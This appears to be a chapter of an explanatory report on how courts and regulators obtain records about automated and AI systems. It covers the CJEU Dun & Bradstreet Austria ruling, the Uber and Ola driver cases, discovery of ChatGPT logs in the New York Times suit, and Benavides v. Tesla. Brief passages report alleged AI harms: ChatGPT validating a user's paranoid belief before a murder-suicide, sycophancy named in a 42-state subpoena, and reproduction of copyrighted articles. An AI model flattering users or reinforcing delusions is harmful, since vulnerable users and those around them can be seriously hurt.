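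The public gets less access to the records than X's lawyers did. A committee of the US House of Representatives first made the decision public in January 2026, months before the Commission published it, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. When someone asked for X's risk assessment, the Commission refused under a general presumption against disclosure. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this to be maladministration because officials had not examined the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. Parts of a file may need to stay secret, but a blanket rule prevents outsiders from judging whether the regulator is using the records well.

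Finally, the Commission has limited staff for a growing workload. With ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox designated, 28 companies now fall under the strictest DSA rules, by Law360's count, and the AI Office must also supervise general-purpose models. The Commission charges large platforms a supervisory fee under the DSA to help pay for enforcement, but even with that money, it takes time to build a staff who can examine a recommender system or a language model. Outside researchers can do some of the work, as the French study of X's advertisements showed, but they need usable data, which X has until mid-January 2027 to start providing.

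## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: one person's right to an explanation of an automated decision

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets a person whom a computer has turned down for a loan or a phone contract ask the company for their own data and an explanation. This is a much smaller power than that of the European Commission, which can demand a platform's internal documents on its own authority. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided how much a company must explain, and what happens when it says the explanation is a trade secret.

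### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain how it had used her data. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

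D&B gave CK very little information, and it may have been wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and showed her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the operator had turned her down because she might not be able to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled against D&B. The ruling became final, but D&B gave CK no further information. She asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such orders, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying that D&B had already provided enough information, and CK then sued over the refusal.

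The Vienna court that heard the case appointed an expert, who said D&B would have to disclose the personal data that went into the score, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

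### What counts as an explanation

Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on someone or affect them about as seriously.

The operator, not D&B, had refused the contract. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had already established that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without this rule, the scoring company could say it had made no decision, and the operator could say it did not know how the score was calculated.

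In CK's case the Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company must give one even if its system is complicated. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision and ask for a human to intervene, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for the decision.

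A company therefore cannot satisfy Article 15 by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. In the invented case of Marta's loan, the bank could tell her that earning €300 a month more would have given her the 50 points she needed.

Such an explanation is also easier to slant. The statement about Marta's income could be true and still leave out that an address in another district would have had the same effect. The ruling does not forbid disclosing the formula, but the Court quoted official guidance that companies do not necessarily have to reveal the full algorithm. CK therefore could not count on getting what the expert wanted her to have.

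The words "actually applied" offer some protection. The Court said that if the operator had relied on a different profile from the one CK saw, she was entitled to that profile, and D&B had to explain why the two results differed. She also had a right to see her personal data and check that they were correct. But the Court did not give her a way to test the explanation against the model, and the Vienna judges had warned that without one, a company could supply false information. An explanation under Article 15 is still the company's own account, although the recipient can challenge it before an authority or a court.

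### Who gets to see the trade secret

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a country cannot settle in advance a question that depends on the facts of each case.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in understanding the decision against the company's interest in secrecy and the privacy of anyone else involved, then decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

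This is a real gain because the company no longer makes the decision. Marta's vendor could no longer end the discussion by claiming a trade secret, and would have to show the secret to somebody.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court should check that the company's explanation was accurate. In its answer, the Court mentioned only the weighing of interests. An authority could therefore read D&B's formula and decide that CK did not need to see it, without ever checking whether it produced her score. A conscientious authority would check, but it would need the staff to do so, and the judges in Vienna had needed an outside expert even to draw up the list of documents. CK would also have trouble arguing against a decision based on material she had not read.

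The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). So the case went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK had won an order that was supposed to be enforceable.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for two ride-hailing companies had earlier used the same rights with more success. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three of their cases on 4 April 2023. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases in support of members of a British drivers' union.

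In one case, six Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian company, asked about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Four other Uber drivers lost their income from the app when Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and they wanted an explanation.

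The drivers won most of what they asked for. The court ordered both companies to hand over specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it treated several of the companies' decisions as automated, including those about assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers.

Three of the four drivers won on the closed accounts. Uber had people reviewing such cases, but it had not shown that these reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Nobody had heard the drivers' side either.

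An employee at Marta's bank confirmed the refusal, so the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that it owed her no explanation of the model's logic. A court that followed the Amsterdam approach would ask whether the employee could have overruled the score in practice.

The Amsterdam judges were also firmer about trade secrets. They found that companies could not use them to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The later EU ruling, which also binds Dutch courts, is somewhat more favorable to companies because it lets them ask an authority or court to examine the material privately before the other side sees any of it.

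In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to give information to two of the drivers whose accounts it had closed, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Their union, ADCU, reported that the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. At that rate, refusing for a full year would cost about €1.5 million. Uber could easily afford that if it thought its fraud detection methods were worth protecting. Still, the money was due to the drivers, and CK had no comparable daily penalty to put pressure on D&B.

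### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It lets a person subject to a decision made with a high-risk AI system ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the article's text.

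Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in that it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a person made the final choice. Marta's bank therefore could not avoid it by saying that an employee made the decision. But Article 86 covers only AI, whereas the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind. If D&B did give a few facts equal weight and add them up, its score might not count as AI. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system, which may know only what the vendor has told it. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

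On paper, people can already use Article 86. It is in the act's ninth chapter and kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, while the rules on high-risk systems that the July 2026 amendment postponed are in the third. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The applicant's reading fits the wording better, but somebody will probably have to go to court to establish it.

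Complaints under the act go to national market surveillance authorities, and many countries have been slow to appoint them. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its overview in the summer of 2026, only eight of the 27 member states appeared on the Commission's list of contact points, three of them provisionally.

### One person, one decision

An explanation, like Marta's log, covers only one person's case. CK might learn that her address had counted against her, but not how many of her neighbours had lost points for the same reason. The list of other people's scores that the expert wanted might have given her some idea of the number. Under the ruling, D&B could object that the list contained other people's data, and the authority or court would decide whether she saw it. Data protection authorities can demand such records for their own investigations.

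People can overcome this limit by asking together. If a hundred drivers each request their own data and pool the answers, they can compare fares or closed accounts, which none of them could do alone. They need an organisation to collect and analyse the data, and even with help, workers often do not know enough about a platform's systems to ask for the right information. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, recommends that every EU country be required to let organisations bring data protection cases without a mandate from a particular person. The GDPR currently leaves this choice to each country.

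Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. Complaining to a data protection authority is free, but CK's complaint led to proceedings before two Austrian courts, a city authority and the Court of Justice over a contract worth €120 a year. Hardly anyone would go through that for the money, and companies know it. A union and a non-profit supported the drivers. But later applicants can cite CK's case instead of arguing the same points again, and a company that knows it will lose may answer sooner.

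### The proposal to limit access requests

The Commission wants to narrow these rights. In November 2025 it proposed changes to data law, separate from the amendment to the AI Act, that would let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person is abusing the right for "purposes other than the protection of their data". An analysis on the legal website Mondaq gives this wording and notes that companies would have to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". The Commission says the changes would simplify the law and could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

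The Uber and Ola drivers wanted their data partly to challenge how the companies treated them at work. Many European courts have no equivalent of American discovery, so an access request may be a worker's only way to get evidence from an employer. In 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. Under the proposal, a company could try to treat purposes like these as abuse.

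Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and concluded that workers would have found it harder to win. Uber could also have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud checks to carry out its contracts with drivers, because the option of using a human instead would no longer prove that automation was unnecessary. The institute is not neutral, and the study was a thought experiment about the Commission's original text. Mondaq calls the practical effect speculative, since a request would still have to be "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

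Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, published a different criticism, that a test of motive cannot work. A company cannot know why someone wants their data, and anyone could claim to be interested in data protection. The change could still do harm, because a company could refuse first and leave the applicant to prove it wrong, and CK's case shows how long that can take.

The other EU institutions seem less enthusiastic about parts of the plan. A draft that circulated among the member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to the rules on automated decisions, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, a draft report by two European Parliament committees largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions and individual rights (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital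 Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides can negotiate the final law. Until they finish, people can still ask for their data without giving a reason.

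## Chat logs as evidence in lawsuits against OpenAI

American discovery reaches much further than the request made by the customer known as CK, who spent years trying to get an explanation of one credit score. A plaintiff can demand any record that bears on the case, including records about strangers. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI over copyright, have used discovery to obtain more than 100 million ChatGPT conversations. Families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death can use the same process, though they often need only one person's chats.

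### How a private log becomes evidence

Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath in a deposition. A company must also send someone to answer on its behalf about topics the other side lists. The requests must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the burden must be proportionate to what is at stake. If the company refuses, the judge can order it to comply and punish it if it disobeys.

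The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles. The Times and the publishers that joined it, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in court, asked for evidence about the training data in February 2024 and for chat logs in May and June. The training data would show which articles OpenAI had copied, and the logs would show how often ChatGPT repeated them to users. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Harm to the market for the original counts against fair use, so it matters whether people can read the news in ChatGPT instead of paying for it.

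OpenAI let the publishers' experts search the training data only in a "sandbox", a closely controlled room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that a change the publishers had requested wiped the folders on a temporary drive, and that they only had to rerun their searches. Whoever was at fault, outsiders who work on the company's computers can lose their work this way, and Illinois's SB 315 lets developers put auditors in a similar position.

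### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a chat about 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the company from erasing these chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats. OpenAI complained that the publishers wanted it to keep all its data, whether or not it was relevant.

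On 13 May 2025, Wang ordered the company to save, and store separately, any chat logs it would normally have erased from then on, including conversations that users had deleted. Sam Altman said the publishers' request "sets a bad precedent". Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, ordinary deletion would remove the most useful evidence first.

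On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that ended the order and let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September. The company still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged. The order was much stronger than the letter that state attorneys general sent OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, because a court can directly punish a company for breaking its order.

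### Why the publishers wanted a sample

OpenAI had kept tens of billions of conversations, far too many to hand over or analyse, but experts could estimate from a random sample how often ChatGPT reproduced an article. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, less than 0.05% of what it held. OpenAI had argued that this was "surely more than enough", according to the National Law Review.

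In October 2025 OpenAI changed its mind. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) proposed to search the sample itself for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles and hand over only the conversations it found. In November Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations, and it appealed. OpenAI (2025) argued in the appeal that the conversations were private and that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with their claims. Wang found that the publishers had not conceded this. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy objection a pretext for withholding evidence.

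Wang gave two main reasons for insisting on the whole sample. First, a conversation that contains no copied text can still bear on fair use, because it shows what people use ChatGPT for. Second, she thought the users had enough protection, because the sample was a tiny share of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs and how they could use them. A separate order gave the same logs to the authors suing OpenAI in a related class action, as OpenAI (2025) noted when it updated its appeal.

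Stein affirmed her ruling on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps, and he replied that ChatGPT's users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. He also noted that OpenAI had found no precedent requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery, as News Plaintiffs recount.

The point about voluntary disclosure is the least convincing. Someone who describes an illness to a chatbot has agreed to share it with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers, and the people in the sample were not parties to the case. Removing names does not always protect them, since a person may be recognisable from the story they tell. In practice, their privacy depends on the protective order and on controls that, according to OpenAI, are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

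But OpenAI's narrower proposal would have let the publishers see only what OpenAI's own search had found, with no way to tell what it had missed.

### What the sample can prove

OpenAI now relies on the logs it fought to keep. In OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company reports that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations:

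24 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

The publishers' experts ran their own analyses and, by OpenAI's account, found even lower rates, from 0.00011% to 0.000002%. The longest passages anyone found were 29 and 43 words. The rates differ widely, but experts on both sides found such copying very rare. Their agreement is much stronger evidence than a figure from OpenAI alone, because the publishers had an incentive to find more copying.

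A very low rate of copying can still produce many copies. If 20 million conversations are less than 0.05% of those OpenAI had kept, it had kept more than 40 billion, which would contain at least 48,000 copied passages at the same rate. OpenAI can cite the low rate to argue that ChatGPT does not replace a newspaper, and the publishers can cite the number of copied passages to argue that copying was not a rare accident.

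The 24 cases are all exact matches. The publishers also complain of close summaries, which a search for exact matches would miss, although Stein has already ruled that a summary does not infringe copyright if it shares only facts and ideas with the article. The sample also cannot show which articles OpenAI used for training, because a model can be trained on an article and never reproduce it.

The publishers' experts tested the models directly for memorised text. OpenAI says the experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models that the public cannot use, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. They recovered less than 4.4% of the text of those articles on average. This kind of test measures how much a determined person could extract from a model, but the logs are the record of what ordinary users received.

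A filter could also have kept the rate down. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older conversations from before it began to block copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). They do not seem to have changed the rate much. According to PPC Land, the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, or fewer than one per million.

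### What a court can do about missing logs

On 9 July 2026 the Times and 16 other news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled discovery. The Times's lead lawyer accused OpenAI of lying to the court. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), which describes the request, is a reprint of a report from the Times, a party to the dispute.

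Some of the criticism comes from Wang herself. OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion items, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Wang had also pointed out that OpenAI spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations before refusing to hand them over. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never intended to produce them, and that "neither bode well for OpenAI".

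The most serious allegation concerns sworn evidence from Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee. In May 2025 he declared that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and that building one would be expensive. He testified on the company's behalf in January 2026, but Wang found him poorly prepared and ordered a second deposition. News Plaintiffs say he admitted in April that OpenAI could search its logs. By June 2023 the company had also collected 78 million conversations with the personal details already removed. Most of his answers are blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders know them mainly from the publishers' description.

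OpenAI told the publishers in May 2026 that those 78 million conversations had been available for inspection in the sandbox for over a year. If so, the experts had been able to open the dataset all along, but nobody had told them what it was.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's order of May 2025. More than a million conversations chosen for the sample had disappeared before OpenAI could produce them, and the company replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, the replaced conversations make up nearly 9% of the sample.

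Federal rules treat lost records differently depending on what the company did. If it disobeyed an order, the judge can bar it from using certain evidence or treat a disputed fact as proved. If it failed to keep electronic records it should have kept, and this harmed the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

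The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to make it pay their costs. They also want the court to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. That request goes too far, given how little copying their own experts have found. Even if the replaced conversations had contained copied text ten times as often as the others, the rate would have been only about two in a million. The publishers have a stronger complaint about the billions of chats that OpenAI erased before anyone drew the sample, because nobody can now estimate what those chats contained. If the judge only makes OpenAI pay costs, future defendants might also conclude that they can delete evidence for a small financial penalty.

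OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery.

The motion was still pending on 4 September, when OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on questions where the facts are not really disputed. The publishers held back their claims about ChatGPT's answers until the court had dealt with the sanctions. Their request for judgment against OpenAI therefore covers only training, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) explains. So the logs they spent two years pursuing may play little part in their arguments for the first big ruling. The American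 government has taken OpenAI's side on fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that both sides were still waiting for the summary-judgment ruling in early November.

### Two lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. They could quote the chatbot's replies in their complaint without waiting for discovery, so OpenAI had to answer a detailed accusation from the start.

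OpenAI used the same conversations in its defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had told the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. The company filed the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check whether either side has quoted them fairly.

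Both sides in the Raine case know what ChatGPT wrote, but they disagree about whether it caused Adam Raine's death. This can't be settled from the chat log, because the log does not show what he would have done without the chatbot. To show that OpenAI was careless, his parents also need the company's test results and internal messages, which were not on his phone.

The family of Suzanne Adams started with far less of the chat history. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. The bank could quote conversations largely from videos that Soelberg had posted online, and it said in its complaint that OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. The account was not Adams's, so her estate could not simply log in and read it.

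Soelberg chose which conversations to post, so they may not be typical. The rest could contain worse replies, or attempts to calm him down. OpenAI argued in the Raine case that only the whole chat history gives a fair picture, which makes it awkward for the company to withhold a full history from a victim's family. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason for caution, since the conversations are also the private records of a dead man whose own relatives may object to their release.

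OpenAI called the Adams case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Soelberg's estate has also sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case or pause it while the state case proceeds (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*, 2025). His ruling addressed which court should hear the dispute and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

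In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI in California's state courts, and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Coordination usually means that one judge settles disputes over evidence for all the families, so they should not each have to fight for the same company documents. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

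### The subpoena from 42 states

On 12 June 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a 42-state coalition. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that the subpoena demands records about advertising, how ChatGPT keeps people engaged, how OpenAI handles health data, and how the chatbot treats children and older people. It also covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The families' complaints describe similar behaviour, but each is about one user.

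An attorney general can usually demand records while still deciding whether to sue. The Raines had to sue first, and their discovery has to relate to their claims. The states can ask how ChatGPT responds to children in general without naming a child it has harmed. They can also seek penalties and product changes on behalf of the public.

A family has little control over such an investigation. The states may keep what they find confidential, settle on terms the family dislikes, or drop the matter. Any penalty may go to the state, whereas the Raines would receive the damages if they won. OpenAI can also resist a state's demand until a court enforces it, as California says the company did after the Hugging Face attack.

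OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). It has some reason to, because the subpoena came about a week after it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Harvey points out that a company has to disclose an investigation of this size to investors.

### The price of going to court

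Courts can obtain records that no AI law discussed so far would make public. The March 2026 order made OpenAI hand over the 88 million conversations and parts of its president's private journal. Sworn testimony is also harder to revise than a blog post, because lawyers can compare it with the documents and call the witness back.

The sums at stake are far larger than the fines in California's SB 53. Copyright law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work. The publishers' experts say OpenAI used 6.3 million of their articles for training, according to PPC Land. At $750 per article, damages would be at least $4.7 billion. OpenAI disputes that damages should be counted per article, and it may owe nothing if the training was fair use. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors.

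Few people can afford to litigate that far. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences over the evidence. They asked for the chat logs in the spring of 2024 and received a readable sample in January 2026. A family without a newspaper's budget usually needs a law firm that will work for a share of the damages, and such a firm will prefer cases where the family already has the chats.

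Discovery also exposes the plaintiffs to scrutiny. OpenAI accuses the Times of deleting evidence of how Times staff used OpenAI's models. In October 2026 the publishers' side withdrew a study after OpenAI showed that the plaintiffs' lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this. This scrutiny is good for the evidence, because each side has a reason to look for flaws that a friendly auditor might overlook.

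The public sees only part of the evidence these lawsuits produce. In the September filings, both sides blacked out much of what they consider their best material. Most civil cases also settle before trial. A judge must approve a class action settlement, such as the one in the authors' case against Anthropic, but a single family can usually settle in private and agree not to discuss the terms. That may be the right choice for the family, but other users may never learn what the chatbot wrote or what the company knew.

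If OpenAI has erased a conversation and the user kept no copy, a court usually has no other way to obtain it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the plaintiffs could recover crash data from the vehicle itself.

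## Benavides v. Tesla: crash data that the plaintiffs had to recover

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control the car's speed but needs a driver ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

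McGee settled separately with Benavides's family and Angulo. The family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. The plaintiffs needed the car's record of the crash, which Tesla said it did not have. But a copy had survived on a chip in the wrecked car, and the police had kept the chip.

### The missing snapshot

After a crash, a Tesla sends the company a "collision snapshot", a package of data that includes what the car's cameras detected. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post investigation, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car in this case uploaded its snapshot automatically, and Tesla's headquarters automatically confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

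Tesla should have been able to find its copy easily. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla's system indexes each snapshot by the unique number of the car's Autopilot computer, then stores the files under a trip identifier, and staff can search by either. But a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Both accounts could be true if, for example, someone deleted the index entry but left the files in storage.

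About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. One computer ran the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician copied some data onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

Riso had the record but had to rely on Tesla to read it. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that switching on the computer can start a software update and put the stored data at risk.

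### How the plaintiffs recovered the data

By 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers had spent years asking Tesla for the snapshot and were preparing to go to trial without it. That summer they got the two computers back from the Highway Patrol and consulted greentheonly, a pseudonymous hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected that this was what he would do if he wanted to destroy evidence, and after long negotiations Tesla agreed to let him extract the data.

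In October he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data, which the car had marked for deletion but never overwritten, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that Tesla had not thought it had the data and, because the data helped its case, would never have hidden it. That is some evidence against a deliberate cover-up, though a company cannot know a record is helpful until it has looked. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for Tesla's failure to produce the data to be an accident.

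Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company repay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. If companies that failed to find a record only had to repay such costs, they would have little reason to search harder, because most plaintiffs have no wrecked computer from which to recover the record.

Another Florida judge, Michael Robinson, was much harsher in a different wrongful death case. In October 2025 he found that Tesla had "acted willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" for two court orders, Electrek reported. A later Electrek article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly attributes this sanction to the judge in the Benavides case.

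### What the jury saw

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video of the moments before the crash. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead, then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds.

Both sides relied on the video. Smith said it showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said it showed the car failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. The jury could accept both points, because a careless driver and a badly designed system can both contribute to a crash.

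The snapshot could not show whether a reasonable carmaker would have designed Autopilot differently. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs alleged that the car lacked three features: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The video bears mainly on the braking, and the plaintiffs depended more on expert witnesses for the other two.

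In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) says that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. The car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact. Tesla also says that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

### The verdict and the part the data played

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others:

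$19.5m + $23.1m + $200m = $242.6m

In its motion, Tesla gives a slightly lower figure for compensation, $42.3 million, but the same total, $243 million. Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of the award.

The video showed the jury what the car had detected, but testimony about the missing snapshot also suggested that Tesla had something to hide, so the contents of the recovered data may not fully explain the verdict. Tesla says that three witnesses testified only about its handling of the data. Bloom eventually ruled that this issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she rejected Tesla's request for a corrective jury instruction. The plaintiffs' lawyers could still argue in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects.

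Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' main experts, told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Neither she nor Tesla can speak for the jurors, but Tesla quotes her remark because it wants a new trial, and its case for one is stronger the more the dispute swayed the jury.

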